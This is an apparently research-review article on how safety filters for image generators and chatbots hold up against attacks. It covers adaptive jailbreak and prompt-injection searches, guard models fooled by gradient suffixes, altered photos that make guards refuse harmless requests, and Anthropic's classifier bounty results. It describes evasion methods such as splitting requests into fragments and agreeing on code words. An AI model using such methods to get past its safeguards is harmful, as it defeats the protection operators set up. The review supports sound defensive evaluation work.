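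At the default setting, Stable Diffusion's safety checker still classified 14% to 20% of the final pictures as harmful. The system had flagged at least 94% of the prompts in each set, so most of these pictures came from flagged prompts, and the remaining weakness seems to be mainly in the blurring.

### The same defences on four sets of attacks

In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put their detector inside the image generator FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that processes words and picture together. FLUX.1 has 1,368 attention heads, which control how much each part of the picture draws on each word. The method records how strongly every head responds to a word and compares this pattern with the patterns for risky concepts and for 100 ordinary objects. If the pattern is closer to that of a risky concept, the method reduces the word's influence on the picture.

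They tested this and six older defences on four published sets of prompts designed to produce nudity. ESD and UCE change the generator's weights, Safree filters the prompt's embedding, and CASG redirects the picture as it forms. The table shows how many risky pictures remained, as a rounded percentage of the number without any defence:

| Defence | I2P (931 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | UnlearnDiff (142) | Ring-A-Bell (80) |
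|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 97% | 100% | 96% | 32% |
| Safree | 85% | 136% | 91% | 110% |
| UCE | 54% | 39% | 77% | 108% |
| ESD | 52% | 36% | 77% | 110% |
| CASG | 51% | 66% | 62% | 97% |
| New method | 41% | 28% | 59% | 69% |

The new method did better than the six older defences on every set of prompts. But on Ring-A-Bell, the keyword filter left fewer than half as many risky pictures as the new method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain that Ring-A-Bell prompts tend to combine several explicit terms, which a word list can catch. The keyword filter made no difference on MMA-Diffusion. A defence's ranking therefore depends heavily on which old attack the prompts come from.

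Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can query the protected generator, but they test only with the fixed prompt sets. The new method still left 28% to 69% of the risky pictures even though nobody searched for its weaknesses, and an attacker who did search could probably produce more.

The percentages also depend on what the detector counts as nudity. In a separate test with 100 openly sexual prompts, 45.9% of the detections remained with the new method, but more than half of those were bellies and armpits. Human raters scored the pictures from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (clearly explicit). The average was 3.70 without the defence and 2.39 with it, so the method clearly helps but doesn't reliably block sexual content.

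### Removing the concept instead of filtering it

A filter leaves the generator able to draw the banned content, so any reworded or disguised request for it might get past the filter. Developers can instead try to remove the concept from the generator. If the generator cannot draw lock-picking, no prompt will produce a picture of it, so the operator doesn't need to recognise every wording.

Removing a concept after training is unreliable, though. In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) compared many methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Concept Ablation, which retrains the generator, reduced the success rate of one set of attack prompts to 5.6%, but another attack, Ring-A-Bell, still succeeded 90.8% of the time. Their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to push the prompt's embedding away from the banned concept, reduced the average success rate across four attack sets from 87.1%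 to 4.3%. Another method, MACE, reached 1.7% but requires retraining the generator.

These results may not carry over to other generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 88.1% to 10.9%. On FLUX.1, risky pictures were slightly more common with UCE than with no defence. The two studies scored pictures differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolate the banned concept while training the generator. They split the caption of each training picture in two. For example, "a brass lock pick on a table" would become "a lock pick" and "a brass object on a table". They feed the banned object's name to a detachable part of the network and the rest of the caption to a shared part. After training, they discard the detachable part. The generator can still use what it learned about brass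 and tables but, ideally, cannot draw a lock pick.

For their main experiment, they used ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. They allowed 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and related animals, and treated the other 869 as unsafe, including garbage trucks and cauliflowers. They compared the Pristine generator with one trained on all the pictures and one trained only on the allowed pictures. The table shows how often each produced the banned object:

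| Type of prompt | Trained on everything | Pristine | Trained on allowed pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 67% | 0% | 2% |
| Describes it without naming it | 32.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell attack | 33.14% | 3.91% | 1.73% |
| MMA-Diffusion attack | 22.67% | 2.30% | 1.73% |

The first two rows are for a generator with Stable Diffusion's design. In a newer transformer design, descriptions that didn't name the banned object produced it 6.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the generator trained on everything.

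Sundara Rajan and colleagues do not say whether they optimised the attack prompts against Pristine. If they optimised them against the generator trained on everything, the low leakage shows only that those prompts don't transfer to Pristine. The attacks were also a weak test of Pristine, because even on the generator trained on everything they produced the banned object much less often than asking for it by name did.

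Two results that don't depend on the attacks also support Pristine. At least with the Stable Diffusion design, Pristine produced banned objects from indirect descriptions no more often than a generator that had never been trained on them. Reattaching the discarded part brought the banned objects back in 42% of pictures with that design and 62% with the transformer, which suggests that most of what the generator had learned about them was in that part.

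The separation was less complete on CC12M, a much larger and more varied collection of pictures, with 11 banned categories including weapons and copyrighted characters. The generator trained on everything produced banned content for 29.06% of the prompts that asked for it, compared with 1.63% for Pristine and 0.11% for the generator trained only on allowed pictures. On a test of how well pictures follow harmless prompts, Pristine scored 82.31, compared with 84.21 for the generator trained on everything and 79.30 for the one trained only on allowed pictures.

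An operator can add a concept to a similarity filter by storing one more vector, but Pristine's developers must choose the banned concepts before training. A determined user might also build up a banned scene from permitted parts. Yang and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone could ask for red liquid instead of blood. Sundara Rajan and colleagues therefore present their method as a supplement to filters and to removing concepts after training.

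### Making a filter block harmless pictures

An attacker may also want a filter to block harmless content. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered harmless photographs so that multimodal guard models, which judge a picture together with the user's text, would classify them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online, and anyone who used one in an ordinary request would get a refusal.

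Shi and colleagues used each guard's weights to alter pictures so that their embeddings moved towards those of varied unsafe pictures. They could change each pixel's colour values by at most 8/255 or 16/255, and didn't know what text a user would send with the picture. When they tested the four guards with realistic requests that they hadn't used to make the alterations, the guards blocked 70% to 86% of the altered pictures. The guards blocked at most 0.4% of the originals, partly because Shi and colleagues had replaced any request that led a guard to block an unaltered picture.

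The altered photographs still show the same harmless scene to a person, so these changes in verdict are clear failures. Ordinary image processing prevented only some of them. On one guard, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

The altered pictures rarely worked on a guard other than the one they targeted. Pictures optimised against Llama Guard 3 Vision got past LLaVA Guard only 0.9% of the time, while pictures optimised against LLaVA Guard itself succeeded 79.2% of the time. Disguised prompts may transfer better than pixel changes, but testing a guard only with attacks made for another can make it look far more robust than it is.

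## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter?

Someone who is refused lock-picking instructions is likely to reword the request and try again, which a static test doesn't capture. Security researchers therefore judge a defence against the strongest attacker who knows its design. Otherwise, a weak defence could pass just because the attacker didn't know how it worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers.

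### Lessons from image classifiers

For more than a decade, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Variants of simple, known attacks broke many published defences, including some from leading conferences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Florian Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that defences need to be tested against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

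In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks on ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, showing that an attacker can alter a picture to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Similarly, an attacker facing a safety filter must get past the filter and still get an answer from the model behind it.

According to Nasr and colleagues, image classifiers trained on attacks prepared in advance quickly failed against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of change included in that search.

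Automated attacks on text are slower and take more computation than those on images. GCG, a well-known gradient method for text, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find 20 tokens to add to a prompt. Many developers of language model defences have instead tested them on published prompts or with brief, generic searches. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image classification ten years earlier.

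### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

To support that claim, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

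The attacks used four kinds of search, all of which repeat the same loop: propose an input, score the result, and use the best attempts to propose more. The gradient attack was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). The reinforcement learning attack used a language model that had five tries per session and became more likely to write whatever had scored well. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The human search was a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants, who could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission.

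Defences that add protective instructions to the prompt stopped almost none of the attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the evolutionary search succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 95% against Prompt Sandwiching. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks. Training the model on examples of attacks didn't work either. The attack success rate originally reported for MetaSecAlign was 2%, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

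Two more defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Reinforcement learning got past Data Sentinel in every case. The evolutionary search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and 95% when it had information about the paper and the implementation.

People did better than the automated search when Nasr and colleagues compared them on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

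### What the four filters added

The remaining four defences were filters that screen text for injected instructions. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, and the others are small classifiers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The evolutionary search could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. An attempt counted as a success only if it got past the filter and the agent carried out the planted instruction:

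| Filter | Stock attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

These rates describe the agent and the filter together, so each filter's contribution is the difference from the first row. With Gemini, three of the filters lowered the success rate by only 6 to 10 percentage points. PromptGuard made no difference with GPT-5 Mini. (Nasr and colleagues excluded some tasks from Protect AI's results, which may be why its rate is higher than with no filter.) Attacks also took few queries. With Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one.

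PIGuard contributed the most, at 29 points with Gemini and 26 with GPT-5 Mini. But with PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Some of the filter's apparent robustness may come from blocking too much in general, just as Granite Guardian blocked harmless prompts with odd spelling. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate.

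Nasr and colleagues say the filters fail because many successful inputs resemble routine office notes and don't openly try to override the user's instructions. A filter could catch these inputs only by blocking many harmless notes as well. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider filters useful as a limited part of a wider defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

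The contest also produced hundreds of successful attacks on systems with filters, although participants did not know whether a defence was present. Its success rates per submission are hard to interpret. On the same task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that some reused prompts that had already worked on one of them.

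A later test by another group also found a gap between static and adaptive results, though a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on the static attacks, which included PIGuard.

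### Do the results carry over to harmful-content filters?

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, call prompt injection and jailbreaks fundamentally different problems. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself. "Email the guest list to Mark" is routine if the user wrote it but an attack if a stranger planted it, so a filter may not be able to tell which it is from the text alone.

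A request for lock-picking instructions is different, because what the operator forbids is part of its meaning. The attacker has to hide that meaning from the filter while leaving it clear enough for the chatbot to answer. The reply has to contain the instructions in some form, so a filter on the output may still catch them. Harmful-content filters therefore have an easier task in some respects, and many are far larger than the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested. For both reasons, the percentages from those tests shouldn't be applied to harmful-content filters.

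The underlying weakness does carry over to harmful-content filters, which are also learned classifiers whose scores an attacker can try to lower. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three well-known guard models and on their own defence, LADE. LADE looks at the probabilities a chatbot assigns to the first token of its reply and blocks requests that produce a pattern typical of harmful ones.

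They first used GCG to find tokens that would make the chatbot start a harmful answer, without considering the guard. They then extended the attack so that it also lowered the guard's harm score, using 200 steps with 128 candidates each. These are the shares of harmful prompts that each defence caught:

| Defence | Attack aimed at the chatbot only | Attack aimed at the chatbot and the defence |
|---|---|---|
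| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92% | 0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The right-hand column covers only 50 prompts, but the drops are far too large to be chance. Llama Guard 3 looked perfect until the attacker adapted to it. This is the clearest sign that guard models can fail against adaptive attacks, as the injection filters did.

The test has limits, though. The attacker needed the guard's weights, which are public for these models but not for most commercial filters. Lee and colleagues report only whether prompts got past the defence, so some that did may not have drawn a useful answer from the chatbot. Suffixes from this kind of search are usually gibberish, which a separate check for unnatural text might catch. Lee and colleagues also compared the guards with their own method, and they point out that fooling a separate guard is easier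 than fooling a defence that reads the chatbot's internals.

Attackers can also succeed without access to the weights. SneakyPrompt did so against a classifier that screened prompts for an image generator. Together, these results make it likely that a persistent search can defeat a filter that screens only requests and allows repeated attempts. They are weaker evidence about systems that hide their scores and also screen replies, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

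In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check of the model's replies, written in ordinary program code, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This doesn't show that a learned classifier would withstand the same attack, because the operator of the code check knows exactly what the secrets are. A filter for a concept such as lock-picking has to generalise, since nobody can list every sentence that explains how to pick a lock.

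### How much an attacker gains from feedback

Each additional attempt gives an attacker another chance to get lucky and can reveal something about the defence. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated these effects in a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In one, a coding assistant must keep another user's password secret. In another, an assistant that decides on conference papers must ignore forged review scores. Three language models took turns attacking and defending in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see its earlier ones, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started each attempt with no memory of the others.

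| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against each defender. Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives slightly higher success rates after 15 attempts, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%. In the full paper, the success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so allowing more attempts would probably have led to more successes.

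To find out whether learning mattered, Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies. It failed in all 36 contests, although it also had 15 attempts in each. With the history available, the attacker won 13 of 36. (Two of those wins are doubtful, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.)

The size of the increase after the first attempt partly reflects the benchmark's design. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The defenders were also language models doing a job, not separate filters. But a filter that judges each request on its own gives attackers the same chance to start over.

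In another experiment, the attacker won 57.4% of contests when the defender could not remember earlier attempts and 31.5% when it could. An operator could give a filter a similar advantage by examining a user's recent requests together, though someone might avoid this by using several accounts.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of attacks word for word. The replays worked 67.2% of the time on the same model, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. The altered photographs of Shi and colleagues also transferred poorly.

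### The attacker's ability matters too

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill as well as the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents work together on each attack. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could make 320 attempts in all. They tried to make a target model take an action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring.

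Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted 150 attempts in all or nearly all of the 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it resisted 150 attempts in only 87% of scenarios, and the share fell to 66% at the full budget. A tester with only the weaker attackers could have reported almost perfect resistance. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safety classifiers for these tests, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

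A smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older model, left Google's external defences on. A public attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while a version of the paper's own attack succeeded in 6, using at most 25 queries per scenario. Both rates are low, but the difference again shows that a defence's score depends on the attack used to test it.

Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that attacks written by people may be reaching their limit, because attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this is a static test that reuses existing attacks on new models, so it doesn't show how well people would do if they could adapt to those models. It therefore doesn't overturn the finding that people outperformed the automated search in 2025.

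### How to recognise a weak adaptive test

Some tests described as adaptive measure very little. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that compares each request with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts. If none is similar enough, a language model checks whether the request follows one of the strategies described in 30 research papers. A separate agent examines the chatbot's reply. The system caught 93.1% of jailbreak prompts at the input stage when protecting ChatGLM3-6B.

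In one adaptive test, Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts. Each prompt went through up to 20 rounds, stopping once it was no longer similar enough to the stored prompts. Of the rewritten prompts, 232 got past the similarity check, 48 got past both input checks, and 20 drew a harmful reply from the chatbot. That is a success rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the unmodified prompts.

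The attacker can always send the original prompt, so an attack that does worse than making no changes can't be the worst case. The worst-case success rate for these prompts is therefore at least 4.9%. An attacker who tried both versions of each prompt would succeed on between 4.9% and 6.3% of them, depending on how many prompts succeeded in both forms.

The search failed because it tried only to reduce similarity to the stored prompts and got no feedback from the other input check or from the chatbot. It even broke prompts that already worked. About 99 of the originals had passed both input checks, so they were already below the similarity limit, but the procedure as described would still have rewritten each at least once. Only 48 prompts passed after rewriting, so at least 51 of the original successes must have been lost. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have weakened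 features that made the jailbreaks effective. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the filter is robust.

Chang and colleagues' other adaptive test added stock instructions to the end of each prompt to see whether the filter would answer "uncertain". They report no reliable manipulation of this kind. However, an attacker only needs the filter to let the prompt through, and the miss rate rose from 6.9% to 14.1% with one of the five additions. The additions may also have made some prompts less effective against the chatbot, which the test doesn't measure. An attacker who chose the best addition for each prompt would presumably get even more prompts past the filter.

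An attack may also fail because its search method is poor, even if the filter is vulnerable. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a random search for suffixes aimed at the guards gave attackers little additional success against Llama Guard. The gradient attack by Lee and colleagues, however, reduced Llama Guard 3's detection rate to 2%. The two tests used different prompts and gave the attacker different access, so their results don't contradict each other. But someone who saw only the random search result might conclude that Llama Guard was hard to attack.

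*RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, tested defences with a published adaptive attack that learns from rewards. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper did not count these runs as evidence of robustness.

An attack can also score well without defeating the defence. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against StruQ, the attacking model learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to continue a repeated phrase. This exploited the scoring rule and revealed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

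After every repair, testers need to search again for prompts that evade the filter. Lee and colleagues found that LADE caught 42% of prompts produced by the AutoDAN attack. After they added examples of the missed prompts to its reference set, it caught 93.5% of other AutoDAN prompts, but its false alarm rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When they ran a new adaptive attack on the repaired version, its detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original version caught 24% under the same attack, so the repair helped, but much less than the first result had suggested.

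## What has testing of deployed classifiers shown?

AI companies have paid hundreds of people to attack the classifiers that guard their chatbots. These attackers couldn't see the classifiers' weights or scores, and they had to get past checks on both the request and the chatbot's reply. Finding a general way past these checks has often taken tens of hours. Skilled attackers have still broken several versions, including one that had survived a paid campaign.

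Most of the detailed evidence is about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Training on rules and rewordings

Sharma and colleagues use "constitution" to mean the lists of topics from which a language model writes the classifier's training examples. In their chemical weapons version, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless examples teach the classifier not to block every mention of chemistry.

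They then rewrite the examples in ways meant to keep the meaning, such as translating, paraphrasing or applying known jailbreak methods, sometimes several at once, and keep the original labels. For the lock ban, the training data would include a request for picking instructions in English, in Welsh and in several paraphrases, all labelled harmful. This directly trains the classifier to label equivalent inputs the same way. A language model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate when they were larger or trained on more kinds of rewriting.

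The finished system has two filters. One reads the request, and the other scores the reply as the chatbot writes it.

### Two systems behind the 2025 results

The paper's main results come from tests of two systems. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more (the central estimate was 4,720). Each tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten target questions about weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers against a list of points that an unguarded model typically includes, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions.

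However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for practical use, so the result shows only that a classifier can be very robust if it blocks a large share of requests.

The second system used improved classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test on 5,681 requests, disguised by methods they had left out of the training data. The system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

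These disguised requests make a better test than many of the earlier ones because Sharma and colleagues removed any that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without safety training. But the test was static, and nobody spent thousands of hours looking for new weaknesses in the improved classifiers. The paper therefore doesn't report any single system that both went through a long human search for weaknesses and had a low false alarm rate.

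*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a public challenge in 2025 in which participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days attacking a version of the classifiers. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of their methods was a fully universal jailbreak.

In the most successful reports from the earlier campaign, participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a harmful question so that it sounded innocent, and others got the chatbot to write very long answers that scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers would have been much less useful than an unguarded model's. They also ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% drew a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed what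 they were asking to get past the filter. Most of these prompts were therefore not functionally equivalent to the original questions. The success rate was about 14% with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers.

One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that kept the system sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the filter flagged it.

### When the meaning is split between request and reply

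Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that could defeat the pair of filters. In one, the attacker scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless material and had the chatbot reassemble them. In the other, the attacker used the innocuous substitute terms mentioned earlier.

Suppose a user and a chatbot agree to discuss lock-picking as if it were cookery. To a filter that checks only the chatbot's reply, the reply looks like a recipe. The same words could be a real recipe in another conversation, so no amount of training would let that filter classify both correctly. The filter on the user's request has access to the agreement but not to the reply that follows. Sharma and colleagues had trained that filter to block attempts to set up a code, but this required it to recognise every new code before the chatbot used it.

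The redesign replaces the request filter with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then checks the request and reply together as the reply is written. A harmful request split into fragments becomes easier to detect once the chatbot starts to assemble them. The existing request filter did this job well without special training, but running it throughout the reply increased the computation needed for filtering by about 50%.

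### A cheap first stage with smoothed scores

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which only suspicious exchanges reach the classifier that requires more of it. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only leads to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It produces a raw score z at every token, and a single odd word can make the score jump. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on the average of the last M = 16 scores:

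z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2, the average is about −1.4, on the harmless side of zero. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 1 have an average of 1, on the harmful side. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Training also has to deal with harmful replies that start innocently. A reply might begin with the history of locks and then explain how to pick one. Because the label covers the whole reply, ordinary training would push the probe to score the history as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the probe's harmfulness score at that token. With only two tokens, scoring −2 and 3, the second would get over 99% of the weight. The innocent opening then has little effect on training, while a confident false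 alarm in a harmless reply gets a heavy penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two classifiers, so an attacker has to evade detectors that respond to somewhat different things. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

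The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and averages the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been harmful, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their own version of the older design is a fairer comparison, and it refused only 0.073%:

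| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Share of traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

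The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two earlier systems, and there is less evidence on robustness than the table suggests.

### How much the vulnerability counts can show

An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the separate filters, but the comparison is based on small counts, 13 and 2.

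An exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries in the two campaigns, or 24.5%. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in its share. The probability that two or fewer would do so is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

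A gap this large in the new design's favour would therefore appear about 25% of the time even if the redesign had made no difference. The same calculation comparing the final system with the separate filters gives about 15%. The test treats the vulnerabilities as independent, so the evidence is weaker still if one person reported several versions of the same idea.

Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which lowers the probability to about 0.045. That is modest evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the campaigns differed in other ways. The classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people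 from reporting partial successes.

Discovery times support the same conclusion, but not conclusively. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. But that figure is one person's estimate for one attack, and the other serious vulnerability in that system took under 30 hours to find. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, and the only serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

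Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 580 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in that time.

### Attackers outside the bounty programme

The bounty programme also found no attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had missed these in 569,000 queries, which makes it less reassuring that none was found for the final system in about a third as many.

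In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, described an automated attack whose only feedback was whether each request was blocked. They reported that it produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and defeated the input classifier guarding OpenAI's GPT-5.

The attack took months of expert work to develop and set off a great many flags. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary user would probably have lost access. They attacked the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of 27 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began its trial of the final system, so the result probably applies to an earlier version than the final system. Davies and colleagues argue that this is a basic weakness of learned classifiers, and they recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as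 judging each one.

This result indicates that hiding a filter's confidence score makes search-based attacks harder but not impossible. Nasr and colleagues had given their search access to each filter's score, so hiding it had looked like a way to stop such attacks.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document published with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards, covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and classifiers guard it against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of these safeguards removed. The hacking safeguards use the same design as the final Constitutional Classifiers, in which a probe reads everything and a second model helps decide. On one set of hacking tasks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was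 trying to evade the safeguards, so this result measures how well they recognise undisguised misuse.

Anthropic's launch announcement reports that an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. SC Media adds that the programme involved about 100,000 attempts, and that two jailbreaks worked on a specific task. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a hacking task and could go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

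Part of this robustness comes from blocking more requests. Fable 5's classifiers redirect flagged requests to Opus 4.8 in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above. Anthropic chose to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A filter that broad only has to recognise the topic of a reworded question, which is probably easier than telling whether the question is dangerous.

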